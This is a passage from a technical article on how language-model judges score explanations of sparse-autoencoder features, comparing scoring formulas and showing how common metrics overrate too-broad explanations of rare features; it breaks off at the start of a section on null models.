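# How language model judges mis-score explanations of neural network features

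## How language models write and score explanations of features

A large language model is a neural network that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network produces thousands of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, often one at a time. A feature here is a single such number that is high on some inputs and zero or low on others. It fires when its value is above zero. An explanation is a short text describing which inputs make the feature fire, such as "names of rivers".

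The obvious candidates for features are neurons, the units out of which engineers build the network. They make awkward objects of study, because most neurons fire in several kinds of context that have little to do with one another. Researchers therefore train a second, small network on the activations of the first. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a list of activations $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

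$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each entry of $h$ is one feature. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$ small. The first term measures how badly the copy $\hat{x}$ matches the original $x$. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so training favours copies that need only a few of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied dictionaries in which fewer than 60 features were active at once.

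SAE dictionaries have too many features for people to explain by hand. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, list dictionaries of 16,000 to 34 million features. They released 256 dictionaries for one mid-sized model, half with about 32,000 features and half with about 128,000, for a total of about 21 million. Spending one minute on each feature would take a person roughly 175 working years. Neurons pose the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 of them, and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a public summary of the first large attempt at automation, gives the poor scaling of manual inspection as the reason for the project. SAEs are still in active use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include work on a new variant.

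The way out was to give both halves of the job to language models. One model, the explainer, looks at passages on which a feature fires and writes the explanation. Another, the judge, gets the explanation and has to predict the feature's behaviour on further passages. How well the predictions match the record becomes the explanation's score. (Many papers call the judge a "scorer" or a "simulator".)

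### One feature from start to finish

An invented example is a feature that fires on the date in "applications must arrive by 30 June" but stays at zero on the date in "she was born on 30 June". At first, people know only the feature's position in the dictionary, not what makes it fire. SAEBench, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, includes an automated procedure for such a case. Karvonen and colleagues outline the procedure, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the details in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*.

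A program first runs about two million tokens of text through the model and the dictionary and records the feature's activation at every token. It then takes windows of 21 tokens from the text, each with a central token and ten on either side. Twelve windows come from the feature's highest activations. Seven "importance-weighted" windows come from the rest of its range, chosen at random with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Another ten are chosen at random from the whole text.

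The explainer receives ten of the top windows and five of the weighted ones, with double angle brackets around each token where the feature's activation exceeds 1% of its maximum. It then describes in a few words when the feature fires, for example "dates that set a deadline".

That leaves 14 windows for the test: two top, two importance-weighted and ten random. The program shuffles them, strips the marks and hands them to the judge together with the explanation. The judge replies with the numbers of the windows in which it expects the feature to fire, or with "None". A window counts as firing if any token in it passes the same threshold, and the score is the share of right answers:

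$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the feature fires in window $m$ and 0 if it does not, $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's answer coded the same way, and the bracket equals 1 when the two agree. Suppose the judge picks both top windows and one of the weighted ones. It misses the other weighted window, "the rent is due before the end of the month", on which the feature fires weakly, and it wrongly picks a random window that mentions somebody's birthday. It gets 12 of 14 windows right, so the explanation scores 0.86. Wang and colleagues in one place call this measure average precision, but their formula is for accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge and sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary.

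Other pipelines have the same structure but differ in details such as what the explainer is shown. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in the full paper behind OpenAI's summary, introduced the approach, with GPT-4 in both roles. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and showed the explainer the five with the highest activations, as a column of tokens with a number beside each representing its activation. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, found that this layout took 2,338 tokens per prompt, while the plain excerpts followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens took 959 and gave explanations that were about as good or better.

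Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 examples of 32 tokens each and compared ways of choosing them. Using only the examples with the strongest activations led to concise explanations that missed the weaker activations, while using examples from the whole range sometimes led to explanations too vague to be useful. For the deadline feature, the strongest examples alone might yield "closing dates for applications", and the whole range might yield "dates and times in official writing". In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) describes a method for Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations. This method also shows the explainer the tokens that a feature makes the model more likely to produce next.

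Some features fire too rarely to reach this stage. On a sample of ten million tokens, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the features in one dictionary of 131,000 fired no more than 200 times, and 15 percent did not fire at all.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues set the judge a harder task than picking windows. Given only the explanation and a fresh excerpt, it has to predict the activation at every single token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$ in the test excerpts:

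$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t-\bar{p})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In the phrase "must arrive by 30 June", with each word counted as one token, the deadline feature's true values might be 0, 0, 0, 8 and 10. If the judge predicts 0, 0, 1, 8 and 9, the correlation is 0.99.

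A real test uses several excerpts. Because features fire so seldom, a handful of random excerpts may contain no firing at all, in which case the true activations do not vary and the formula is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore reported two versions of the score, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The "random-only" version uses five random excerpts, and the "top-and-random" version uses five of the highest-activating excerpts plus five random ones. The second version is steadier but gives more weight to strong activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the top-and-random version for SAE features but requires the feature's activation to vary within each random fragment, so those fragments are not chosen purely at random.

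Correlation was a stand-in from the start. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the costlier measure behind it, ablation scoring. There the researcher overwrites the neuron's activations with the judge's predictions while the model runs, and checks how far the model's output moves. With $m(x)$ for the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ for the predicted activations and $\mu$ for the neuron's average activation, the score is

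$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(m(x, n{=}\mu),\, m(x))]}$$

where $D$ is a distance between two sets of output probabilities (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over tokens). Predictions that do no better than the neuron's average get 0, and perfect ones get 1. Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy for this and relied on it for most of their results. Of the 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly.

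Simulation is still used, but its setup varies in ways that affect how to read the scores. *NeuronScope* (2026) computes the correlation on held-out text, which was not used to write the explanation. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a paper on a new type of SAE, had its judge predict activations on the same sequences the explainer had used. This is a weaker test because it doesn't penalize an explanation for fitting quirks of those sequences. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses simulation alongside three other metrics.

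### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation misdirects effort, because whether an SAE feature fires matters more than how strongly. Such a feature is inactive nearly all the time; by their figure, the contexts that activate it make up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant ones. They therefore treat the explanation as a classifier and test how well it sorts passages into firing and non-firing.

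In detection, the judge is given whole passages and predicts whether each one makes the feature fire. The SAEBench run above is a version of this task with a small test set. In their experiments on design choices, Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages for each feature. They drew the firing passages equally from each tenth of the activation range, so weak firings counted as much as strong ones. The judge doesn't have to identify which token makes the feature fire. Given the explanation "dates that set a deadline", it only has to detect that the passage about applications contains such a date.

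Fuzzing returns to individual tokens by showing the judge passages in which brackets surround some of them. The judge must say whether the bracketed tokens fit the explanation. If the explanation is about dates, the judge should answer yes to "Applications must arrive by «30 June»" and no to "«Applications must» arrive by 30 June". In 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, described how it built such a test. It took seven firing passages from each tenth of the activation range, for a total of 70, and marked five of each seven correctly and two incorrectly. In the incorrectly marked passages, it bracketed randomly chosen non-firing tokens, matching the average number of correct tokens per passage.

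An explanation can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, or the reverse, because fuzzing tests it on individual tokens and detection on whole contexts. Paulo and colleagues therefore advise running more than one task where possible. With the open model Llama 70B as judge and 100 passages per feature, they estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs 588 dollars for detection and 676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs about 3,600 dollars if the judge processes all tokens at once, which requires access to probabilities that many commercial providers do not share, and about 18,700 if it processes them one by one.

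### Rubric grades

Scoring with a rubric requires no prediction. He et al. gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the 20 passages on which a feature was most active and asked for a description and a grade from 1 to 5. A 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, and a 4 means a clear pattern with one or two. A 3 means a clear overall pattern with quite a few exceptions, a 2 means a broad theme without structure, and a 1 means no discernible pattern.

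For the deadline feature, all 20 passages would contain a due date. The grade would be 5 whether the description was "dates that set a deadline" or just "dates", because the rubric measures how consistent the examples are with each other and the description is not tested on other passages. The grading also leaves out passages where the feature activates weakly or not at all, a limitation He and colleagues point out. They graded 768 features this way and found no significant difference between two types of SAE. When they read the examples themselves, they agreed that about a tenth of the features had no pattern, but they could not reliably tell the grades from 2 to 5 apart.

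### The measures of accuracy

Detection, fuzzing and the SAEBench score are all computed from counts of right and wrong yes-or-no answers, which a few standard measures summarise. Suppose an explainer had described the deadline feature less precisely, as "dates", and someone checked this description against 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
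| Passage contains a date | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Passage contains no date | 2 | 908 | 910 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two firings in the second row are deadlines without a date, such as the rent.

| Measure | What it counts | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | passages on which the feature fires, out of all passages | 20 of 1,000 = 2% |
| Recall | firings that the explanation covers | 18 of 20 = 90% |
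| Precision | covered passages on which the feature fires | 18 of 90 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | "yes" answers where the truth is yes | 18 of 20 = 90% |
| Specificity | "no" answers where the truth is no | 908 of 980 = 92.7% |
| Accuracy | right answers of either kind | 926 of 1,000 = 92.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | 91.3% |

Recall and precision describe the explanation, while sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's answers, which are the test here. The table assumes a judge that identifies every date and nothing else. Recall and sensitivity are equal only for such a judge.

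Balanced accuracy corrects for test sets with unequal numbers of firing and silent passages. EleutherAI's detection test had 50 firing passages and 20 silent ones, so a judge that answered yes to everything would have an accuracy of 71 percent. Its sensitivity would be 100 percent and its specificity zero, giving a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. When the numbers of firing and silent passages are equal, accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal too. "Dates" scores well on most lines of the table but badly on precision, so the choice of formula can favour some explanations over others.

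### Two errors in one score

In the SAEBench run, the explanation "dates that set a deadline" lost two points for different reasons. The window about the rent contains no date, so the judge applied the explanation correctly when it answered no. The explanation was at fault because it was too narrow. In the other window, the explanation was right about the feature, but the judge misapplied it to a birthday, which is a date that sets no deadline. The score deducts one fourteenth for each error and doesn't record whether the explanation or the judge caused it.

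For any test passage there are three facts to keep apart: whether the feature fires ($F$), whether the passage fits the explanation as a careful reader would understand it ($E$), and what the judge answers ($J$). Explanation error means that $E$ differs from $F$. Judge error means that $J$ differs from $E$. The score compares $J$ with $F$ and skips the middle term. Since each of the three is a yes or a no, two errors on the same passage cancel, and the share of wrong answers is

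$$P(J \neq F) = P(E \neq F) + P(J \neq E) - 2\,P(\text{both errors})$$

Suppose an explanation is wrong on 10 percent of passages and the judge errs independently on 10 percent. Their errors cancel where both are wrong, so the combined error rate is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.18, and the score is 82 percent. The score would be the same if only the explanation or only the judge erred, on 18 percent of passages. More errors can cancel when one model is both explainer and judge. For example, the model could see only due dates in its examples, write "dates" as the explanation, and then read "dates" in the same narrow sense when judging. The explanation would score well but mislead a reader who didn't know the feature.

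Judge error is easy to demonstrate by scoring the same explanations on the same passages with different judges, because any difference in the scores then comes from the judge. EleutherAI made this comparison and found that detection and fuzzing scores changed with the size of the judge, and Paulo and colleagues report lower scores from smaller judges. In their simulation tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores on average than Llama 70B for the same explanations, though the two gave similar scores in detection and fuzzing. EleutherAI also found that its judge failed almost completely on the wrongly marked passages in fuzzing, even though the wrong marks fell on random tokens, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model. These results don't establish how much of the error for a given feature comes from the judge, since that would require knowing $E$.

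### What researchers do with the scores

The most public use of these scores is to compare dictionaries. *Jumping Ahead* averaged simulation scores over 1,000 features from each SAE and reported a small improvement from one design to the next. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 dictionaries, and Wang and colleagues scored 90 to see whether dictionaries with better scores also give better control over a model's output. Averaging over many features reduces the effect of a judge's random errors, but not of errors that consistently favour one kind of feature. When designs differ this little, a modest bias could determine their ranking.

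Researchers also use scores to choose between explanations and between the methods that produce them. Paulo and colleagues propose using scores as a feedback signal for training explainers and as a filter for bad explanations. OpenAI had GPT-4 come up with counterexamples and revise its explanations based on how the neuron responded, and counted the revisions a success because the scores rose. When scores are used to choose between two explanations of one feature, errors don't average out across many features. In a test with 14 windows, a single answer changes the score by about seven percentage points.

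Finally, researchers use scores to choose which features to study. Lee and colleagues tested their prompts partly on neurons whose published explanations had scored above 0.35, which they considered more interpretable. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the original prompt scored slightly higher than the others on those neurons. Lee and colleagues attributed this to how the neurons were selected, since the published scores had come from GPT-4 with that same prompt. The lead disappeared on randomly chosen neurons.

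## What the scoring formulas reward

Even if the judge always answered as a careful reader of the explanation would, the score would also depend on the passages in the test and the formula that turns the answers into a number. Several common combinations of passages and formula would still give almost the same score to a correct explanation and to one that is ten times too broad.

### A perfect judge and a broad explanation

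Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 out of a million passages of ordinary text. One explanation is too broad, as "dates" was for the deadline feature, and covers those 1,000 passages plus 9,000 others. Another is too narrow, as "closing dates for applications" might be, and covers 500 of the 1,000 and no other passages.

| | Exact | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages covered | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
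| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| F1-score | 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Average SAEBench score | 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The last row is an average over many draws of SAEBench's 14 windows. It assumes that the feature fires in none of the ten random windows and that the narrow explanation covers half of the four windows where the feature does fire.

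The feature is silent on nine in ten of the passages that the broad explanation covers. The explanation's balanced accuracy is still high, because its sensitivity is 100 percent and the 9,000 false alarms are only 0.9 percent of the 999,000 silent passages. Balanced accuracy ranks the broad explanation well above the narrow one, while F1 ranks it well below. The first ranking could suit someone who wants to find every firing and can tolerate false alarms. The second could suit someone who wants to know what distinguishes this feature from similar ones, and so can't tolerate them. But balanced accuracy also puts the broad explanation only half a percentage point below the exact one, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which the difference is that small.

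In a small test the error usually disappears altogether. A silent passage drawn at random has a 0.9 percent chance of exposing it, so the chance that ten such passages all miss it is

$$\left(1-\frac{9{,}000}{999{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.91$$

With the 100 silent passages that Paulo and colleagues used, the chance of catching no false alarms is still 40 percent. A researcher would need about 330 silent passages to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, and one false alarm in 330 answers hardly changes the score.

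EleutherAI described the same problem using a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is just "the word 'stop'", a judge in a simulation test can predict activity at every "stop" and still get a high correlation. EleutherAI called simulation biased toward recall for this reason. It thought its own detection and fuzzing tests had a similar bias, because random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It expected the problem to grow as larger dictionaries produce rarer and more specific features.

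### The score for answering "none"

SAEBench's formula is plain accuracy, so a judge can get a high score without reading anything. If the feature is rare and none of the ten random windows makes it fire, a judge that answers "None" is right on 10 of 14 windows and scores 0.714.

This floor affects how to read other published scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which reports several of SAEBench's measures, lists automated interpretability scores of about 0.80 to 0.84. If those come from the standard 14 windows, they are only 30 to 45 percent of the way from the score for answering "None" to a perfect score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also scores detection by plain accuracy, and for one analysis it keeps only features that score above 0.7, to remove poor explanations. The strictness of that cut-off depends on the mix of firing and silent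 passages. Answering "None" would pass with SAEBench's mix, but it would score 0.5 and fail if there were equal numbers of each.

For a feature that fires on most passages, the advantage passes to the opposite answer. Let $p$ be the share of random windows on which the feature fires. The average scores for the two constant answers are

$$\text{"none"}: \frac{10(1-p)}{14}, \qquad \text{"all"}: \frac{4+10p}{14}$$

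The scores for "none" and "all" are both 0.5 at $p = 0.3$. At $p = 0.8$, "none" scores 0.14 and "all" scores 0.86. A perfect judge given the empty explanation "any English text" would say yes to every window, so that explanation would also score 0.86. The narrow explanation in the table has the same average score, though it correctly predicted half of a rare feature's firings and had no false positives.

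Balanced accuracy removes this floor but does nothing about the broad explanation.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned such examples into a general check. They noticed that nearly all the scores in 19 earlier studies, though they looked different, compare two lists: the neuron's activation on each input, $a$, and whether each input contains the concept named in the explanation, $c$. Asking people whether an explanation fits a neuron's top images, for example, amounts to measuring recall, because nobody checks the images on which the neuron does not activate. The rubric of He and colleagues has the same limitation.

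Their motivating example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision also gives "dog" and "cat" a perfect score. Only "pet" gets a perfect score from intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of inputs that both contain the concept and make the feature fire by the number that do at least one of the two.

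The two tests apply this idea to any formula by damaging a list of correct labels. The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting each positive label with probability one half:

$$c^-_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 0.5\end{cases}$$

The extra-labels test imitates an explanation that is too broad. It keeps all the positive labels and turns each negative label into a positive one with probability $\|c\|_1/(n-\|c\|_1)$, where $\|c\|_1$ is the number of positive labels and $n$ is the number of inputs. On average, this doubles the number of positives. A sound formula should score the altered labels lower than the correct ones. After rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1, Oikarinen and colleagues measured the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001 on average, and required it to exceed 90 percent.

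They ran both tests on real neurons in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and on simulated "ideal" neurons that fire exactly when the concept is present. The ideal neurons had five firing rates, from about one half down to one in 10,000. The labels are assumed to be correct until the test introduces errors, so no judge is involved and the results concern only the formulas. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage for real neurons, then for ideal ones.

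| Measure | What it computes | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pass both* | | | |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | Pearson correlation | 99.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 |
| Cosine similarity | correlation without subtracting the averages | 99.5 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall | 95.6 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 |
| F1-score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 |
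| IoU | inputs with both, out of inputs with either | 93.6 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 |
| *Favour broad explanations* | | | |
| Recall | firings that the concept covers | 98.7 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | 98.7 / 100 | 53.7 / 60 |
| AUC | chance that a firing input ranks above a silent one | 95.0 / 100 | 59.2 / 60 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Pearson correlation | 87.8 / 100 | 60.3 / 43.6 |
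| *Favour narrow explanations* | | | |
| Precision | covered inputs on which the neuron fires | 45.7 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | the same average with neuron and concept swapped | 64.2 / 60 | 99.5 / 100 |
| Inverse AUC | AUC with neuron and concept swapped | 52.8 / 60 | 100 / 100 |
| MAD | mean activation with the concept minus mean without | 59.8 / 60 | 99.3 / 100 |
| *Weak on both* | | | |
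| Accuracy | inputs on which neuron and concept agree | 23.8 / 60 | 70.4 / 69.7 |
| Spearman correlation | correlation of ranks | 64.1 / 67.2 | 49.2 / 44.1 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | correlation of ranks | 80.0 / 100 | 59.8 / 19.7 |
| *Inconclusive* | | | |
| WPMI | log probability of the concept on firings, less a penalty for common concepts | 95.9 / 100 | 58.8 / 100 |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with neuron and concept swapped | 99.2 / 100 | 95.6 / 89.5 |

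The most common scoring formulas are among those that fail. SAEBench uses accuracy, and OpenAI used correlation with top-and-random sampling. EleutherAI used balanced accuracy, and Paulo and colleagues in effect did too.

The extra labels in this test were scattered at random, whereas a real explanation that is too broad, such as "animal", is wrong about related things like bears but not about bridges. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 1,000 neurons that each stand for one image category, using the category's superclass in the WordNet hierarchy of word meanings as the broad concept. They call the results essentially identical. The same formulas did pass, but some of the percentages changed a good deal. Balanced accuracy rose from 0 to 64.5 percent and AUC from 17.5 to 52.1, probably because many superclasses contain three or more categories. This makes them more than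 twice as broad as the neuron's category and pushes the drop in score just past the 0.001 threshold. When the researchers separately tripled the number of labels instead of doubling it, accuracy passed for the neurons they tried, but balanced accuracy reached only 63.6 percent.

So the verdict on accuracy depends partly on the size of the error and the cut-off. With unlimited data and no noise, a fall of 0.001 would be enough to put the right explanation first, but it can't be detected with 14 windows or with a judge that errs on a few percent of them.

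A formula can pass both tests and still be a poor choice. Cosine similarity passes both, but it depends on a neuron's average activation, and adding the same constant to every activation ruined its performance. Correlation is unaffected by such a shift, and it also ranked first when Oikarinen and colleagues compared formulas on neurons with known concepts.

### Why rare features cause the failures

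The ideal neuron makes the cause easy to calculate. Let $\pi$ be the firing rate, and let an explanation cover every firing but $k$ times as many passages as it should. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-(k-1)\pi, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = 1-\frac{(k-1)\pi}{2(1-\pi)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2}{k+1}$$

The first two expressions approach 1 as the feature gets rarer, whatever $k$ is. There are on average $(k-1)\pi$ false alarms per passage, and these formulas divide their total by the number of passages or of silent passages. The F1-score and IoU compare false alarms with firings instead, so the firing rate cancels. Correlation includes the silent passages, but for a rare yes-or-no feature it is close to the square root of precision times recall, so it also falls when precision falls. For the broad explanation of the feature with 1,000 firings, the correlation is 0.31.

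Simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues agree with the algebra. The table shows how far the score falls when the extra-labels test doubles the positives ($k = 2$). Their rescaling halves the figures for correlation because correlation runs from −1 to 1.

| Firing rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation, uniform | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
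| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.148 | 0.333 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.147 | 0.334 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.146 | 0.333 |

Every formula except recall detects the extra labels when a neuron fires on more than a tenth of inputs. Recall aside, the problem is limited to features that fire rarely, which SAE training is designed to produce.

The table's two entries for correlation differ only in how the inputs were sampled. For the top-and-random version, Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the highest 0.2 percent of activations and 25 at random. Any explanation that covers all the firings gets the first 25 right, however broad it is, so only the random 25 can show that it is too broad. About 80 percent of the time, none of those 25 would be an input that the tenfold-too-broad explanation gets wrong, and its correlation would then equal that of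 the exact explanation. This sampling therefore makes correlation behave much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations with very high simulation scores could have fairly low F1-scores.

### Generated text and narrow explanations

Instead of searching for passages, some researchers have a model write new ones from the explanation. The explanation scores well if the feature fires on them. This measures precision, so it favors explanations that are too narrow rather than too broad. If a deadline feature were explained as "closing dates for applications", the model would write sentences about applications and the feature would fire on all of them. The score would not reflect that the feature also fires on rent deadlines.

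Oikarinen and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. The method labels an input as containing the concept only if the model wrote it to contain the concept. The other inputs usually come from an ordinary dataset, and some of them do contain the concept, so positive labels are missing, just as in the missing-labels test. A formula that passes the test would lower an explanation's score because of these missing labels, so most of these evaluations use formulas that fail it, such as MAD and inverse AUC. That choice is reasonable given such labels, but these formulas don't penalize explanations for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then combining the two into an F1-score. Alternatively, a second model could label all the inputs, both generated and existing.

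Scoring with generated text can also overrate a broad explanation. EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that fires on "don't stop" but is explained as "stop". A model told to write about "stop" might produce only sentences with "don't stop", which would all make the feature fire, so the explanation would look precise. When EleutherAI asked a model for ten sentences for each of 300 explanations, for a significant fraction of them, none of the sentences made the feature fire. EleutherAI could not tell whether those explanations lacked essential context or the model had written poor examples.

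### The case for balanced samples

Cost is the main reason not to draw the test passages uniformly from ordinary text and compute an F1-score. At a firing rate of 0.1 percent, a uniform sample needs 100,000 passages to contain 100 firings. Scaled up in proportion, the 588 dollars that Paulo and colleagues spent on detection for 100,000 features would become 588,000 dollars. Human raters would need the same large samples, and they also get bored. To measure recall, they need to label only the inputs on which the neuron fires, but for most other measures they would have to label every input. Oikarinen and colleagues expect raters' answers to be noisy when hardly any input contains the concept, and they know of no human study that has used a measure passing both tests.

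A balanced sample does no harm to sensitivity or specificity. If the researcher draws the firing passages at random from all firings and the silent ones at random from all silences, the sample estimates both rates without bias. The information about rarity is lost only when a formula averages the two as if firing and silence were equally common. It can be put back by reweighting to the firing rate:

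$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{Se}}{\pi\,\text{Se} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp})}$$

Here Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. For the broad explanation, $\pi$ = 0.001, Se = 1 and Sp = 0.991 give the correct precision of 0.10. Oikarinen and colleagues mention correcting for the sampling as a way to oversample strong activations without failing the extra-labels test. The firing passages still have to come from the whole range of activations, because the top activations alone can't represent the weak firings.

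Reweighting makes precision estimates unreliable in small samples. With 100 firing and 100 silent passages, each silent passage stands for 9,990 passages in the million. The estimated precision is 1 if the sample contains no false alarms, but drops to 0.09 if it contains one. The broad explanation, whose true precision is 0.10, would get an estimate of 1 40 percent of the time. A researcher would need about 3,000 silent passages without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that an explanation's precision is at least one half. The judge also has to be extremely accurate on silent passages, because if it wrongly said yes to 1 percent of them, even a perfect explanation would have an estimated precision of 0.09.

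### Near-miss negatives

Most random silent passages have nothing to do with the feature, so they are little use for testing an explanation's precision. A near-miss negative is a silent passage that resembles those on which the feature fires, such as "she was born on 30 June" for the deadline feature. If ten negatives came from the 9,000 passages that the broad explanation wrongly covers, each would expose the error.

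Close negatives are hard to find without already knowing what is wrong with the explanation. EleutherAI tried passages on which a neighbouring feature fires, one whose decoder direction in the SAE is similar. It put the results in an appendix because its method did not fully account for features that fire together. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead looks for sentences that resemble the firing ones but leave the feature silent. It reports that explanations tend to be too broad and that close negatives refute them more effectively. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help produce counterexamples for features that supposedly track reasoning.

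*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) addresses a related fault, that one explanation can fit many features. It proposes "discrimination scoring", which first finds the features that fire on the most similar sets of passages, measured by IoU. For each of these features, it draws pairs of a positive and a negative passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the positive passage as the better fit. A simpler version needs no further calls to the judge. It divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation, so a score of 0.9 shared by three features becomes 0.3. However, this does not lower the score of a broad explanation that no other feature shares.

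Delisle and Tan (2026) directly compare random and near-miss negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on eight language models and took 100 randomly chosen active features from each. One model wrote the explanations and another judged up to 50 firing passages per feature, first against 50 random silent passages and then against up to 50 silent passages on which a feature with a similar direction fired. With Qwen explaining and Mistral judging, the average AUC over the eight models was 0.79 with random negatives and 0.68 with near misses, where guessing gives 0.5. With the roles swapped, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The explanations, the judge and the firing passages stayed the same, so the choice of negatives must account for the fall. The experiment can't separate the effect of broad explanations from that of a judge that struggles with fine distinctions.

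The choice of negatives can also change which SAE looks better. Delisle and Tan compared standard SAEs with a variant trained after removing the direction along which the model's activations vary most. When Mistral explained the 100 most important features in GPT-2, the variant scored 0.05 higher on random negatives (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.09) but 0.01 lower on near misses. When Qwen explained them, the variant scored much higher on both, so the reversal may not be robust. Still, a study that used one explainer and only random negatives would have reported a clear win for the variant.

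A score on near misses depends on how near they are. A test made only of hard cases overstates how often an explanation goes wrong in ordinary text, and research groups that find neighbours in different ways will get scores that can't be compared. Weights help here too. Suppose neighbouring features fire on 20,000 of the silent passages in the million, including all 9,000 that the broad explanation wrongly covers. A sample of 100 from the 20,000 would contain about 45 false alarms, each standing for 200 passages, which gives the right total of 9,000 and a precision of 0.10. Chance would typically change the count by about five, which keeps the precision estimate between 0.09 and 0.11. A sample of 100 from all the silent passages gave a precision of 1 if it contained no false alarms, and about 0.09 or lower if it contained any. The weighted estimate assumes that the neighbouring features fire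 on every false alarm, which can only be checked by randomly sampling the remaining silent passages.

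## Scores for random networks and random dictionaries

A score of 0.85 means little unless we know what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. Researchers usually check this with a null model, a deliberately meaningless version of the thing under study. They remove one ingredient, keep everything else the same and score the result. If the score doesn't change, it can't be evidence that the ingredient was present in the original. It can still be evidence of something else, and most of the disagreement over the experiments below is about what that is.

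An explanation's score depends on the network, the network's input, the dictionary and the explanation itself. Researchers have replaced each of these with a random substitute.

| Random material | What stays the same | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
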